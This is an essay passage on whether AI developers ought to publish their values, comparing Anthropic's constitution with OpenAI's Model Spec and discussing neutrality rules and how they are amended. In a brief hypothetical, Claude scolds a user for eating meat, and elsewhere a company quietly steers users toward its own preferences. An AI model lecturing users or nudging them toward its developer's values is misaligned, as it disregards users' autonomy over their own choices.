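The same claim can hide the company's choices. A developer that believes its model has no values has no reason to list them, and anyone who criticizes a particular choice must first prove that the developer made one. For example, a company that promises objective meal plans can avoid explaining why it chose to include chicken in them.

Developers can make that choice public by stating their values. Anthropic argues that publishing its constitution lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended, and so make informed choices and give useful feedback. If Claude scolded a user for eating meat, a reader could check the constitution to see whether Anthropic intended that or had made a mistake in training.

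The worry is that developers who state their values can more easily justify steering users toward them. Suppose a company announces that it cares about farm animals and then makes every default dinner plan vegetarian. If it had claimed neutrality, the change would have been a scandal, but now it can reply that it told everyone in advance. Few users will have read the announcement, just as few read settings menus. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, complains that Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude and not for people, whereas OpenAI wrote its Spec mainly for human readers.

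This worry is justified when a document only states values, but a developer can also accept a rule that limits how it acts on its values. The company that cares about animals could promise to plan meals around what the family eats and to mention farming only if asked. Anthropic's constitution is openly based on values such as honesty and respect for people's autonomy, and it also requires equal treatment of political opponents. Much of OpenAI's Spec has the same structure. A supporter of neutrality can accept such a rule without sharing the company's reasons for it.

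A company can rewrite its own neutrality rules. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early to make the constitution hard to amend, but notes that Anthropic doesn't say who has to approve changes. OpenAI announced at least five revisions of its Model Spec between September 2025 and October 2026. It publishes a log of changes, so critics can compare versions and see which promises it has removed.
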